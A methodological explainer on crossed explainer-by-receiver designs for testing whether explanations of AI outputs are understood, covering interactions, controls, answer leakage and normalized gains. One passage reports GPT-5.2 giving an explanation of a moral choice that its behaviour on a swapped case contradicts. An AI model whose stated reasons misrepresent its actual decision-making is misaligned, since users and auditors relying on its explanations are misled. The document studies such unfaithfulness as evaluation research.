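# Crossed explainer-by-receiver studies: locating the source of failure when an explanation is not understood

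## Why one explainer and one reader cannot show who failed

AI developers often attach explanations to a system's outputs so that a user or an auditor can tell what the system did and predict what it will do next. A common way to check whether an explanation works is a prediction test, in which researchers show a reader the explanation, ask what the system decided, and count how often the answer is correct. A low count may mean that the explanation lacks the necessary information, that the reader cannot use it, or that the explanation and reader are a poor match. To tell these causes apart, a crossed explainer-by-receiver study pairs each of several sources of explanations with each of several kinds of reader and compares the scores of all the pairs.

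### Five words about a film

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained a neural network to label film reviews as positive or negative, then used several methods to pick out the words behind each label. One reviewer likes the lead actors in *The Pallbearer* but finds the film slow, sees nothing brilliant in it and does not highly recommend it. The network correctly labelled this review negative.

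A method called erasure then produced an explanation. It blanks out the word to which the network gives the most attention, runs the network again, and repeats this until it has collected five words. Here they were "brilliant", "slow", "recommended", "nothing" and "good". The reader was a second, much simpler model, which received those words without the review and had to predict the network's label. It predicted positive.

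The explanation is the most obvious possible cause of the failure. The reviewer wrote that the film was *not* highly recommended, and erasure kept "recommended" but dropped "not". The reader could also have caused the failure, because it was a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, so it could not connect "nothing" to "brilliant".

Two other methods complicate the case. One ranks words by gradient, roughly how strongly a small change to the word would move the network's output, and it selected "not", "nothing", "recommended", "slow" and "brilliant". Although this list includes "not", the reader still answered positive. The other method worked on a slightly different version of the network, which also labelled the review negative, and it selected exactly the same five words. Its reader correctly answered negative, so the same words about the same review failed with one reader and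 succeeded with another. Word order cannot account for the difference, because the readers received the words as an unordered set. The readers themselves differed, because Treviso and Martins trained a new one for each explainer on that explainer's output.

The *explainer* is the method, model or person that produces the explanation, such as erasure. The *receiver* is the person or model that reads the explanation and must act on it. A *message* is one explanation as the receiver sees it (the five words), and an *item* is the input it concerns (the review). The *target* is the model whose behaviour needs explaining (the network). A target can be its own explainer, as when a chatbot gives reasons for its answer.

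*Decoding* means recovering from the message what the explainer had to convey. Researchers usually take a correct prediction of the target's output as a sign of decoding. A *decoding failure* occurs when the receiver has the message but predicts a different output. The prediction is judged against the target's output, not the truth, so if the network had wrongly called the review positive, a receiver who answered positive would have decoded correctly.

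### What a single score leaves open

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, suspect that lay people fail to understand explanations because they know too little machine learning to connect an explanation with a model's behaviour, and because the experts who design explanations misjudge what lay people know. Their 120 participants, none of whom had worked on explainability research, saw explanations of image classifiers and had to pick the most accurate of three networks. The networks gave identical answers on the images shown, so only the explanations could guide the choice. Half the participants then chatted with a human expert whom they believed to be a dialogue system, while the other half read about the explanations on their own.

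The conversations improved comprehension and the solitary reading did not, which is good evidence that conversation helps. It is much weaker evidence about why the original explanations had failed, because an expert who answers questions repairs the message and teaches the reader at the same time. The study also had no group of expert readers, so it could not test the suspected mismatch between expert-made explanations and lay readers by comparing lay readers with experts.

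High scores are ambiguous too. Treviso and Martins chose a simple model as their receiver partly because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. The same concern applies to chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a second model received longer and longer pieces of a first model's chain of thought and had to solve the same problem. When the second model had to answer immediately, its success on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, came largely from finding the answer already written out. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, its own competence mattered more. Another model's reasoning can also mislead the receiver, and *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) separately counts the cases in which it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

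In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge had to predict a model's answers with the help of a chain of thought. Reasoning from Llama, Meta's language model, raised the judge's exact-match score by 24.0 points when Llama was also the target, and by 18.2 points on average when the target was another model. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from information about the question, which helps predict any model's answer, and a smaller part from information about Llama. A researcher who had tested Llama's reasoning only on Llama's answers could easily have credited all 24 points to insight into Llama.

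### Four pairs instead of one

Invented numbers can illustrate the remedy. Suppose two explainers, A and B, each explain a classifier's decisions to lay readers and to experts. The classifier has two possible outputs, and the table gives the percentage of decisions each group predicts correctly.

| | Lay readers | Experts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Explainer B | 70 | 76 | 73 |
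| Mean | 60 | 78 | 69 |

Researchers who tested only explainer A on lay readers would have reported 50 percent, the same as guessing. They might have concluded that A's explanations are worthless, or equally that lay people cannot follow explanations of this classifier. Both conclusions would be wrong, since experts do very well with A and lay readers score 70 percent with B.

Testing one more explainer-reader pair would not have let them identify who failed. If they had added experts, A's score would have risen from 50 with lay readers to 80 with experts, and they would have blamed the lay readers for the 30-point gap. If they had instead added explainer B, lay readers' scores would have risen from 50 with A to 70 with B, and they would have blamed A for the 20-point gap. If they had tested both explainers only on experts, they would have ranked A above B.

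The grand mean of the four cells is 69. Explainer A averages 65 over its two groups of readers, 4 points below the grand mean, so A's *main effect* is −4. Lay readers average 60 over the two explainers, so their main effect is −9. If only these two effects mattered, lay readers with A would score 69 − 4 − 9 = 56. They score 50. The difference of −6 is the *interaction*, the part of a pair's score that remains after subtracting the grand mean and both main effects, and it cannot be attributed to either partner alone.

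| Pair | Score | Grand mean | Explainer | Receiver | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lay readers | 50 | 69 | −4 | −9 | −6 |
| A, experts | 80 | 69 | −4 | +9 | +6 |
| B, lay readers | 70 | 69 | +4 | −9 | +6 |
| B, experts | 76 | 69 | +4 | +9 | −6 |

A's 19-point shortfall with lay readers thus splits into 4 points for the explainer, 9 for the receivers and 6 for the pairing. Of the 30-point gap between A's two groups of readers, 18 points come from the general advantage of experts and 12 from the interaction.

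Even researchers often misread interactions. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995), in *Some Things You Learn Aren't So*, describe a survey in which about a third of 551 active psychological researchers gave a wrong answer on how to interpret one. The usual mistake is to treat the pattern of raw cell means as the interaction, when those means still contain the main effects. In the example, experts with explainer B score well, at 76, yet their interaction is −6, the same as for lay readers with A. The negative value means only that they scored 6 points below the 82 expected from the main effects alone.

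With two explainers and two kinds of receiver, the four interaction values always have the same size and alternate in sign, so the table contains only one fact about pairing. That fact can be described as A suiting lay readers badly or as experts gaining less from B than their general advantage would suggest, and the data give no reason to prefer either description.

Main effects also need careful reading when there is an interaction. In *Factorial ANOVA 2*, Navarro and Foxcroft point out that a main effect is an average over groups and may describe nobody. In their example, two drugs each work with only one of two therapies, and no patient receives an average of the therapies. Explainer A's −4 is also such an average. A is 2 points above the mean of the two explainers among experts but 10 points below it among lay readers, so someone choosing an explainer for lay readers should use the lay-reader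 figure.

### The model behind the arithmetic

Real scores come from particular items, and some items are harder than others. The *Pallbearer* review is a lukewarm one, and any five words from it could mislead somebody. The full account of a score adds terms for this and for chance:

score = mean + explainer effect + receiver effect + interaction + item effects + noise

In symbols, for explainer *e*, receiver *r* and item *i*:

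Y(e, r, i) = μ + E(e) + R(r) + ER(e, r) + I(i) + ε(e, r, i)

Here μ is the grand mean, E and R are the main effects of explainer and receiver, ER is their interaction, I is the effect of the item, and ε is the remaining noise. Within the table, E sums to zero over the explainers, R sums to zero over the receivers, and ER sums to zero along every row and column. A cell's interaction is its score minus its row mean and its column mean, plus the grand mean. For A with lay readers, that is 50 − 65 − 60 + 69 = −6.

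Testing one explainer with one type of reader yields only the sum μ + E + R + ER. Averaging over many items and many readers reduces the noise and steadies the item effects, but it cannot separate the terms of the sum. Adding a thousand more lay readers would only estimate that sum more precisely.

Separating the explainer's effect from the receiver's requires a crossed design. Two factors are *crossed* when every level of one occurs with every level of the other. psyTeachR's *Linear mixed-effects models with crossed random factors* gives the example of four people who each rate the same twelve pictures, which makes 48 ratings, one for each pairing of person and picture. A factor is *nested* in another when each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. If explainer A goes only to lay readers and B only to experts, the receivers are nested in the explainers. The researchers then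 see scores of 50 and 76. The explainers account for 8 points of the difference and the receivers for 18, but the researchers cannot work this out from the two scores. The University of Idaho's *Treatment Designs with Nested or Nested and Crossed Factors* gives the standard equation for a nested design, which has an effect for the first factor, an effect for the second factor *within* the first, and error. It has no interaction term, because one cannot be estimated from the data.

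Nesting is easy to overlook when the readers are all of one kind. The simple readers in *The Explanation Game* shared one design, but each had learned from only one explainer's messages. The trained readers were therefore nested in the explainers, and a difference in score between two explainers could partly reflect what their readers had learned. Similarly, if forty lay people read A's messages and another forty read B's, "lay reader" is crossed with explainer, but each person is nested in one explainer.

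The choice of levels also matters, because researchers nearly always want to generalize beyond the ones they picked. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* warns that traditional methods in psychology treat only the participants as a sample from a larger population, and that this can seriously bias tests when the stimuli are also a sample. Items and messages are samples in the same way as those stimuli.

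### Where the parts come from

Psychologists who study how well people read one another have long had to separate the sender's contribution from the receiver's. In *It Takes Two*, Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008) filmed people talking about emotional events in their lives and had these speakers rate how they had felt moment by moment. Thirty-three perceivers then watched 20 clips each and rated how the speaker seemed to feel. Accuracy was the correlation between the two sets of ratings. It was almost unrelated to the perceivers' self-reported empathy (r = .04) but was related to the speakers' self-reported expressiveness (r = .21). The two traits also interacted, with empathy predicting accuracy only when the speakers were expressive. A study with a single, reserved speaker would have found that empathy doesn't help people read others.

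That interaction was modest and did not clearly replicate, so little should rest on it. *The Influence of Affective Empathy and Autism Spectrum Traits on Empathic Accuracy*, with more than three times as many accuracy scores, again found a clear effect of the speaker's expressiveness but no significant interaction between expressiveness and empathy (p > .44). Both studies tested only for an interaction between these two traits, as measured by questionnaire, so speakers and perceivers could still have suited each other in ways that neither questionnaire measured.

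The other parts have different origins. Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among several sources at once. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced it in 1963, and it became a tool of educational measurement. Research on multi-agent learning contributes *cross-play*, in which an agent that has learned to communicate with one partner is paired with a new one. Treviso and Martins treated explanation as communication between an explainer and a "layperson", drawing on the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis.

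### An effect is a comparison

The −4, −9 and −6 are differences from an average that depends on who took part, so they are not shares of blame. Suppose the researchers had tested A alongside a third explainer, C, instead of B, and that lay readers had scored 40 with C and experts 70. A's messages would be the same, and lay readers would still score 50 with them. But the grand mean would be 60, A's main effect +5, the lay readers' effect −15 and the interaction zero. A would be the better of the two explainers instead of the worse, and there would no longer be a pairing problem.

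The same holds for the receivers. Lay readers score 9 points below the average of lay readers and experts, which shows how the groups differ on this task but not whether the readers are at fault. If the explanations were meant for lay people, both explainers could equally be blamed for those 9 points.

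## Choosing the decoding task and the controls

The main effects and interactions in a crossed study are informative only if the scores measure understanding. If receivers can guess the target's output without reading the message, or if the message simply states it, the scores will measure guessing or copying instead. Researchers therefore need to decide what counts as a correct response, and which control conditions to run, before they recruit anyone.

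### What to mark the answers against

Suppose a model approves or refuses loans. An analyst who has studied the model explains its decisions, and a receiver reads each explanation and says what the model decided. Researchers could score the receiver's answer against the decision the model should have made, the decision it did make, or the decision the analyst meant to convey. Four invented loan applications show how these three decisions can differ.

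| Application | Correct decision | Model's decision | Decision the analyst meant to convey | Receiver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | refuse | approve | approve | approve |
| 3 | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | refuse | approve | approve | refuse |

The model got application 2 wrong. The analyst explained the model's decision accurately and the receiver understood it, but the receiver's answer would be marked wrong if scored against the correct decision. The same scoring would penalize a reader who understands a chatbot's explanation of its own wrong conclusion.

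Applications 3 and 4 are both decoding failures. In application 3, the analyst was mistaken about the model, and the receiver understood the analyst. In application 4, the receiver ignored a good explanation and judged the applicant on the merits, so marking against the correct decision would give the receiver credit. The receiver scores two out of four against the correct decisions and two out of four against the model's decisions, but on different applications. The receiver scores three out of four against the analyst's intentions.

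For a study of decoding, the model's actual decision is the natural standard. Treviso and Martins use it and call the result the *communication success rate* (CSR):

CSR = (1/N) Σₙ [ L(E(xₙ, C(xₙ))) = C(xₙ) ]

For each of N items, the classifier C labels the input xₙ. The explainer E turns the input and that label into a message, and the receiver L (for "layperson") predicts a label from the message. The square brackets equal 1 if the prediction matches the classifier's label and 0 otherwise, so CSR is the fraction of items on which the two labels match, whether or not they are correct.

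The choice of standard can change which receivers look better. Treviso and Martins also tested people on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence (the premise) may support, contradict or leave open the second (the hypothesis). People saw the whole hypothesis and four words that erasure had picked from the premise. Their CSR, the share of pairs on which they matched the classifier, was 72.5 percent, about the same as a machine receiver's 73.5 percent. But they matched the correct label on 83.5 percent of pairs, compared with the machine's 70 percent. People can often work out the right label even where the classifier went wrong, and the instructions may have encouraged this by asking for the label of each pair.

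Treviso and Martins warn that CSR is comparable only between explainers of the same classifier. One classifier may be easier to predict than another, so a crossed study should have every explainer explain the same classifier or treat the classifier as a further factor.

The analyst's intentions are still worth recording, because without them the failure in application 3 looks like the receiver's fault. A human or a language model can state separately what it believes the target did. Erasure has no beliefs, so the second and third standards are the same for such methods. The correct answer is the right standard only when the aim is to help receivers make better decisions, and even then researchers should separately analyze cases where the explainer was wrong.

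### Asking about the same item or a related one

The simplest question to ask the receiver is what the model decided about the item just explained, but many explanations contain the answer. For example, "The model refused the loan because the applicant's income is low" already includes the decision. The experimenter can instead explain one item and ask about a similar one.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of cases. For example, a model would judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its judgement. A second model then predicted the first one's judgement of another patient, who differed in at most two recorded features, such as age or blood pressure.

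The distance between the explained item and the test item affects what a receiver's answer can show. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a receiver who understood the explanation still has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, so a wrong answer need not mean that the receiver misread the explanation. If the two items differ in only one feature, the test cannot show whether the explanation covers features that work in combination. Mayne and colleagues took their neighbouring cases from real data because an earlier method of generating artificial variations had produced medically inconsistent patients.

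A related item can also expose a misleading explanation. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it steered into the men. A receiver who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again. Mayne and colleagues used five predictor models, and across the models they examined for this, between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of explanations left all five with the wrong prediction. When every receiver fails on the same explanation, the explanation is a more likely cause than any one receiver.

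### Four things to compare an explanation with

The most basic control is to give the receiver no explanation. On SNLI, Treviso and Martins' machine receiver agreed with the classifier about 74 percent of the time when it saw only the hypothesis. Agreement rose to 77.9 percent with the four words selected by erasure, so the receiver could reach most of that score without the explanation.

This control matters even more when the receiver is a language model, because it can often do the target's task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict a classifier's labels for texts. They balanced the test items so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a receiver that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the language models scored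 above 70 percent on several datasets. On those datasets, they must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes even if they matched all of its correct labels (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7), presumably because the same texts are hard for both.

Guessing of this kind can hide real differences between explainers. In one of Poché and colleagues' tests, the classifier used biographies to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained the dentist label with terms like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs *against* it. Both methods had the same average score, 71.2 percent, so a crossed study with this task would have found no explainer effect, although the first explanation is plainly more informative. Poché and colleagues tested only fairly small language models without extended reasoning, so stronger receivers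 may make better use of the explanations.

The second control is the answer without reasons. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), in *Explanations*, tested this with people in the United States, using 15 questions about finance, such as whether savings that earn 2.5 percent interest will buy more or less after a year of 3 percent inflation. One group answered the questions and recorded their reasons aloud. Another group answered each question, learned one speaker's answer, either alone or with that speaker's explanation, and then answered again. The share of optimal choices rose from 55.4 to 59.5 percent when participants learned only the answer, and from 55.2 to 62.7 percent when they also heard the explanation.

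The explanation condition improved by 7.5 points, but the control condition, which gave no reasons, improved by 4.1, so only the remaining 3.4 points can count as the effect of explaining. Without the control, Graeber and colleagues would have attributed all 7.5 points to the explanations.

They also split the responses by whether the speaker or the receiver had been right. When the receiver had started with a wrong answer and the speaker had the right one, 42.8 percent of receivers switched after seeing only the answer and 55.8 percent after hearing the reasons. When the receiver had started with the right answer and the speaker had a wrong one, the figures were 23.1 and 22.9 percent. Explanations helped people accept right answers but made no difference to how often they accepted wrong ones. The study counts a correct answer as a success, even when the receiver understood a bad argument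 and rejected it, so it is a study of learning more than of decoding.

The bare answer is a useful control only if the question is about a related item or about the truth. If the receiver has to say what the target did on the explained item, the bare answer is already the correct response, so no explanation can improve on it.

A third control replaces the message with a random one. For film reviews, Treviso and Martins' receiver agreed with the classifier on 67.3 percent of items when given random words from the review and on 92.2 percent when given the words that erasure selected. On SNLI, the figures were 75.8 and 77.9 percent. Compared with random words, erasure's selection therefore raised agreement by about 25 points in one task and two in the other. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a random sentence from the passage improved the prediction of Llama's answers by 4.5 points,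 while the sentence that an attribution method ranked highest improved it by 16.9. Researchers can also shuffle the messages so that each receiver reads an explanation of a different item. This preserves the explanations' length and style but removes the information about the item at hand.

The last control is an explanation that a different model wrote. It tests whether the message contains anything specific to the target. Llama's chains of thought, discussed below, illustrate this control well.

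### Gain over a receiver's own baseline

The 62.7 percent in Graeber and colleagues' explanation condition includes the 55.2 percent that people achieved before they heard anything. A better-informed group might have improved from 80 to 82 percent, finishing higher but benefiting much less. Subtracting each group's baseline separates what the receivers learned from what they already knew.

This can reverse a comparison between receivers. In the invented study of explainers A and B, lay readers scored 50 percent with A and 70 with B, and experts scored 80 and 76. Suppose that without any explanation lay readers would score 50 and experts 70. The gains are then:

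| | Lay readers | Experts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Explainer B | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| Mean | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The experts, who led by 18 points, now trail by 2. Explainer B is still 8 points better than A, and the interaction for A with lay readers is still −6 (0 − 5 − 10 + 9). Subtracting one number from each column can change only the receiver effects, but a baseline that varies from pair to pair can also change the other terms. A bare-answer baseline often varies this way, because different explainers may give different answers.

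A gain of 10 points is also harder to achieve from 85 percent than from 50. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means the explanations allowed perfect prediction, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative value means they made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues found values between 11.0 and 36.5 percent for their 18 models, from raw gains of only 3.8 to 10.8 points.

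Normalizing can change the results of a crossed study even though the underlying answers stay the same. Experts gained 10 of a possible 30 points with explainer A, or 33 percent, and 6 of 30 with B, or 20 percent. Lay readers gained 0 percent with A and 40 percent with B. Experts are now ahead again, averaging 27 percent against 20, and the interaction for A with lay readers has gone from −6 to −13. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data, so that they can't pick the one that favours their preferred receiver, and should publish the raw scores and baselines alongside it. NSG also becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100 percent, because the formula then divides by a very small number.

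Perfect prediction may be impossible, because some targets give different answers to the same question and no explanation can tell a receiver which answer will come up. Mayne and colleagues questioned two models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of a predictor that always knew each model's most likely answer. This highest possible NSG was 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B, compared with a measured 35.6 percent, and 91.0 percent for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 34.9 percent. Inconsistency in the target therefore explains some of the shortfall from perfect prediction, but not most of it.

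### When the message contains the answer

*Answer leakage* occurs when a receiver can get the answer straight from the message without using the reasons. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe an extreme case in which an explainer and a receiver trained together could come to use a full stop for every positive item and a comma for every negative one. The receiver would score perfectly from messages that explained nothing. When Treviso and Martins trained an explainer and a receiver together, they guarded against such codes by barring the explainer from using very common words and, by the end of training, showing it the classifier's label only 20 percent of the time.

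An explanation can leak and still be good. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that about 85 percent of human explanations leak in one collection and 97 percent in another. They proposed adjusting for leakage instead of forbidding it. Their method first checks whether a receiver can predict the target's output from the explanation alone. It then computes the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averages the two with equal weight.

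Pruthi and colleagues object that it is unclear how this average solves the problem, especially when trivial explanations leak the answer. Because leakage is so common, the equal weighting also gives a few explanations too much influence. If 97 percent of 1,000 explanations leak, the other 30 determine half of the score. Reporting the two gains separately, with the number of items in each group, avoids this.

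Hiding the names of the answers does not prevent leakage either. Poché and colleagues tested an earlier remedy that replaces class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that a language model cannot classify the text itself. They added a dummy explainer whose only explanation was the original name of the class. The dummy contained no information about how the classifier decides, yet it beat every real method because it let the receiver work out which label stood for which class. They recommend including a dummy like this in any test with hidden names.

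*Reasoning that Travels* separates copying from reasoning by lengthening the message in ten steps. Three stronger models wrote chains of thought and four weaker models received them, in all twelve pairings. In one condition the receiver had to answer at once, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first. The researchers also recorded where the correct answer first appeared in the text.

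They then looked at the AIME mathematics problems that the first model had solved and the receiver eventually solved too. Receivers that had to answer at once first succeeded at or after the point where the answer appeared in 94.5 percent of cases. Receivers that could continue reasoning first succeeded before that point in 88.1 percent. The researchers would have concluded that receivers merely copy if they had tested only immediate answers, and they could not have distinguished copying from reasoning if they had used only complete chains of thought.

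The 88.1 percent may include problems that the receiver could have solved unaided. Better evidence that receivers used the reasoning comes from 494 cases in which a receiver failed without help and then succeeded when given a partial chain of reasoning that did not yet contain the answer. In about half of these cases, the partial chain had mainly set out an approach, and in almost all the others it had already derived an intermediate result.

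Leakage can also be partial. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles whose solution is a grid of facts about who lives in which house. When receivers had to answer at once, 40.1 percent of their first successes came before the complete solution appeared. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because on average 82.8 percent of the grid had already appeared when these receivers first succeeded. For receivers that could continue reasoning, an average of 37.7 percent of the grid had appeared.

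### Content about this model in particular

A message can be free of leakage and still contain nothing specific to the target. Llama's reasoning helped a judge 5.8 points more with Llama than with other models (24.0 against 18.2), and it is tempting to take that difference as the part that concerns Llama in particular. The full set of gains in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* shows why that is too generous:

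| Source of the reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

The 5.8 points come from comparing values along the first row, where the target changes. Reasoning from any of the models improves predictions of Mistral the least, which lowers Llama's average for other targets. The same comparison along the second row would even suggest that Mistral's reasoning helps less in predicting Mistral than in predicting the other two models. Comparing values down a column keeps the target fixed. On this comparison, Llama's own reasoning improves predictions of Llama by 3.1 points more than the average of the other two sources. The advantage is 1.5 points for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen. With 1,204 pairs of questions, 1.3 points is about 16 predictions.

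So the reasoning contains some model-specific content, but not much. The rest of the gain may come from revealing parts of the passage that both questions in a pair are about. The judge's instructions, as the paper prints them, include both questions and the target's first answer but not the passage. If the judge did not have the passage, any reasoning that quoted it would help the judge predict any model that had read it. That would also explain why even random sentences from the passage helped.

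Mayne and colleagues ran a stricter version of this control. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, so the substitute always supported the same conclusion. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG, and each family's 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. But the substitutes still achieved 88 to 95 percent of the original gain. Most of what helps a receiver predict a model seems to be available to an outsider who has seen only the case and the answer.

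### Faults to look for in a pilot

A small pilot that includes the controls can reveal most faults in a task before the main study. Ceiling effects need particular care in a crossed design because they can create a false interaction between explainer and receiver. If lay readers score 60 percent with one explainer and 80 percent with another, while experts score 97 and 98, the experts may benefit just as much from the better explainer, but their scores are too close to 100 percent to show it.

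The guessing rate also needs to be calculated for each set of items. It is 50 percent with two equally common outputs and 33 percent with three. But if a classifier outputs "positive" 80 percent of the time, a receiver who always answers "positive" will score 80 percent without reading anything.

| Fault | Sign in the data | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Some receivers score near 100 percent with every explainer, and the explainers differ only for weaker receivers. | Use harder items, or ask about related items. |
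| Chance level | A group stays near the guessing rate even when the message names the target's output. | Simplify the question or the instructions. |
| Guessable items | Scores are high without a message, or receivers give the correct label where the target was wrong. | Include more of the target's errors, and use unfamiliar or difficult material. |
| Answer leakage | Receivers succeed from the message alone, or a dummy that only names the output beats real explanations. | Ask about related items, and report leaking messages separately. |
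| Generic help | Shuffled messages, or explanations from another model, work as well as the real ones. | Give every condition the same background text, and choose items on which models disagree. |
| Inconsistent target | The target changes its answer when researchers repeat the question. | Drop those items, or calculate the highest score a receiver could reach. |

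## Choosing explainers, messages and receivers, and assigning them to one another

Besides piloting the task to check that it measures decoding, researchers have to decide before the main study which explainers and receivers to include, how many messages each explainer should contribute, and who will read which message. Mistakes in these choices are hard to correct later, because no statistical analysis can separate two factors that the design has confounded.

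### Particular explainers or examples of a class

Suppose a bank wants to choose between two explanation tools for its loan officers. The explainer is a *fixed* factor in the bank's study, because those two tools are the only ones of interest. A researcher might instead ask how well lay people understand attribution methods in general, meaning methods such as erasure that pick out the influential parts of an input. The explainer is then a *random* factor, because the few methods tested are a sample of the many that exist.

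The same scores support a weaker conclusion about the class of methods than about the methods tested. Suppose the researcher tests four attribution methods with enough readers and items to measure each method's score almost exactly, and the four scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. The bank could choose among these four with confidence. But a different four would have had a different average, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the class mean extends about 9.5 points either side of the observed mean. With twelve methods it would extend 3.8 points, but recruiting more readers would not narrow it. This calculation also assumes that the researcher drew the methods at random, but in practice people tend to test methods that have good software.

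Receivers usually involve both fixed and random factors. "Lay reader" and "expert" are fixed, because the researchers want to compare exactly these groups, but the individuals within each group are random. Language models are harder to classify. If a company plans to use one particular model to audit explanations, that model is a fixed receiver. Three models make a poor random sample of "language models", since models from one developer resemble each other and nobody has a complete list to sample from. Naming the models and limiting the conclusion to them is safer.

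Items are nearly always a random factor, since few people are interested in the particular forty loan applications used in a study. If the analysis treats them as fixed, its conclusions extend to new readers only if those readers see the same forty applications. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, complain that researchers seldom account for this.

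### Nine explanation types and one kind of reader

Many studies vary the explainer and keep the kind of reader constant. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested nine conditions on 136 people recruited online. Each person read eight short passages, each with a question and an answer that supposedly came from an AI system, and judged whether the answer was right. Four of the answers were right. Each person saw only one type of explanation, so every type had 15 or 16 readers.

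Five conditions used highlighting in the passage and four used text, and each set included a no-explanation control. Integrated gradients and conservative LRP automatically score how much each word influenced the answer.

| Condition | Question set | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | highlighting | 80.8 |
| No explanation | highlighting | 79.2 |
| Conservative LRP | highlighting | 72.5 |
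| Words that people highlighted | highlighting | 71.9 |
| Only the answer highlighted | highlighting | 71.7 |
| Explanations that people wrote | text | 76.7 |
| No explanation | text | 72.5 |
| ChatGPT | text | 67.5 |
| Sentences taken from the passage | text | 67.5 |

This design can show whether one type works better than another for readers like these. Pafla and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy within either set (p = .28 and p = .33), but that is weak evidence that the types are equally good. With 120 judgements per type, the gap between two types is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, even before allowing for differences between readers. Pafla and colleagues call the study underpowered.

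The highlighting and text conditions used different questions, so comparing results across them is unsafe. People with no explanation scored 6.7 points lower on the text questions, which suggests those questions were harder. The wrong answers could also differ between conditions, because some came from a language model and others from people.

Because the study has only one kind of reader, we can't tell whether the readers or the explanations limited the scores. The table would look the same whether experts would have scored 90 percent with every type of explanation or only with integrated gradients. A study with one explainer and several kinds of receiver has the opposite weakness, as the invented scores for explainer A showed.

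The largest difference in the study was between items with right answers and items with wrong ones. Across all conditions, people judged 94.7 percent of the right answers correctly but only 52.0 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of 43 points. The best and worst explanation types were 13 points apart.

### Separating the message from its sender

Lie-detection researchers have faced the same problem for decades. In a typical experiment, senders record true and false statements and judges say which are true. Bond and DePaulo (2008) combined 247 samples totaling 12,704 judges and concluded that senders differ more in how easily others detect their lies than judges differ in skill. They put the standard deviation for senders at about seven times that for judges.

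Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, reached a similar conclusion in a study in which English-speaking students judged German speakers they could not understand. But the first of their two experiments had twelve speakers and twelve clips, apparently one for each speaker. With one clip per speaker, we cannot tell whether judges found a clip easy because the speaker was transparent in general or because that clip was unusually revealing.

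Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, separated the effects of sender and message by using several messages from each sender, with more than 45,000 judgements. Messages explained 21 percent of the variance in accuracy, senders explained no detectable share, and judges explained less than 0.01 percent. Whether the message was true or false accounted for 16.8 of the 21 percentage points, and other features of individual messages accounted for the rest.

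Much of what looks like a difference between senders can be a difference between their messages. Levine et al. (2022) analysed an experiment in which 50 people each gave four true and four false answers and judged everyone else's. Accuracy varied more across senders (a standard deviation of 8 points) than across judges (3 points), but each sender's average was based on only eight answers. If accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 points across individual answers, the senders' averages would spread by 8 points even if all senders were equally transparent.

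The message differences that Volz and colleagues found come to only about half of the 8 points once the truth of the message is set aside, so some senders in Levine et al.'s data may really have been more transparent than others. Volz and colleagues also found that senders differed in how well people detected their lies and in how well people detected their truths. A sender whose truths are obvious but whose lies are convincing may look average overall.

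The tiny effect of judges on lie detection is no reason to assume that receivers matter as little for explanations. Most people are about equally poor at detecting lies, whereas knowledge of machine learning could plausibly help someone read an explanation of a classifier. The results on messages and kinds of item are more useful for explanation research. Judges in Levine et al.'s data called 63 percent of answers true, which implies that they recognized about 68 percent of the truths and 42 percent of the lies. Pafla and colleagues' participants similarly tended to accept the AI's answers. If explainer A had mostly explained the AI's right answers and explainer B mostly its wrong ones, A would have looked much better even without explaining better.

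Each explainer should therefore contribute several messages on each kind of item, and the same number as every other explainer. In a decoding task, the most important way to divide the items is by whether the target was right or wrong. They can also be divided by which of its possible outputs the target gave.

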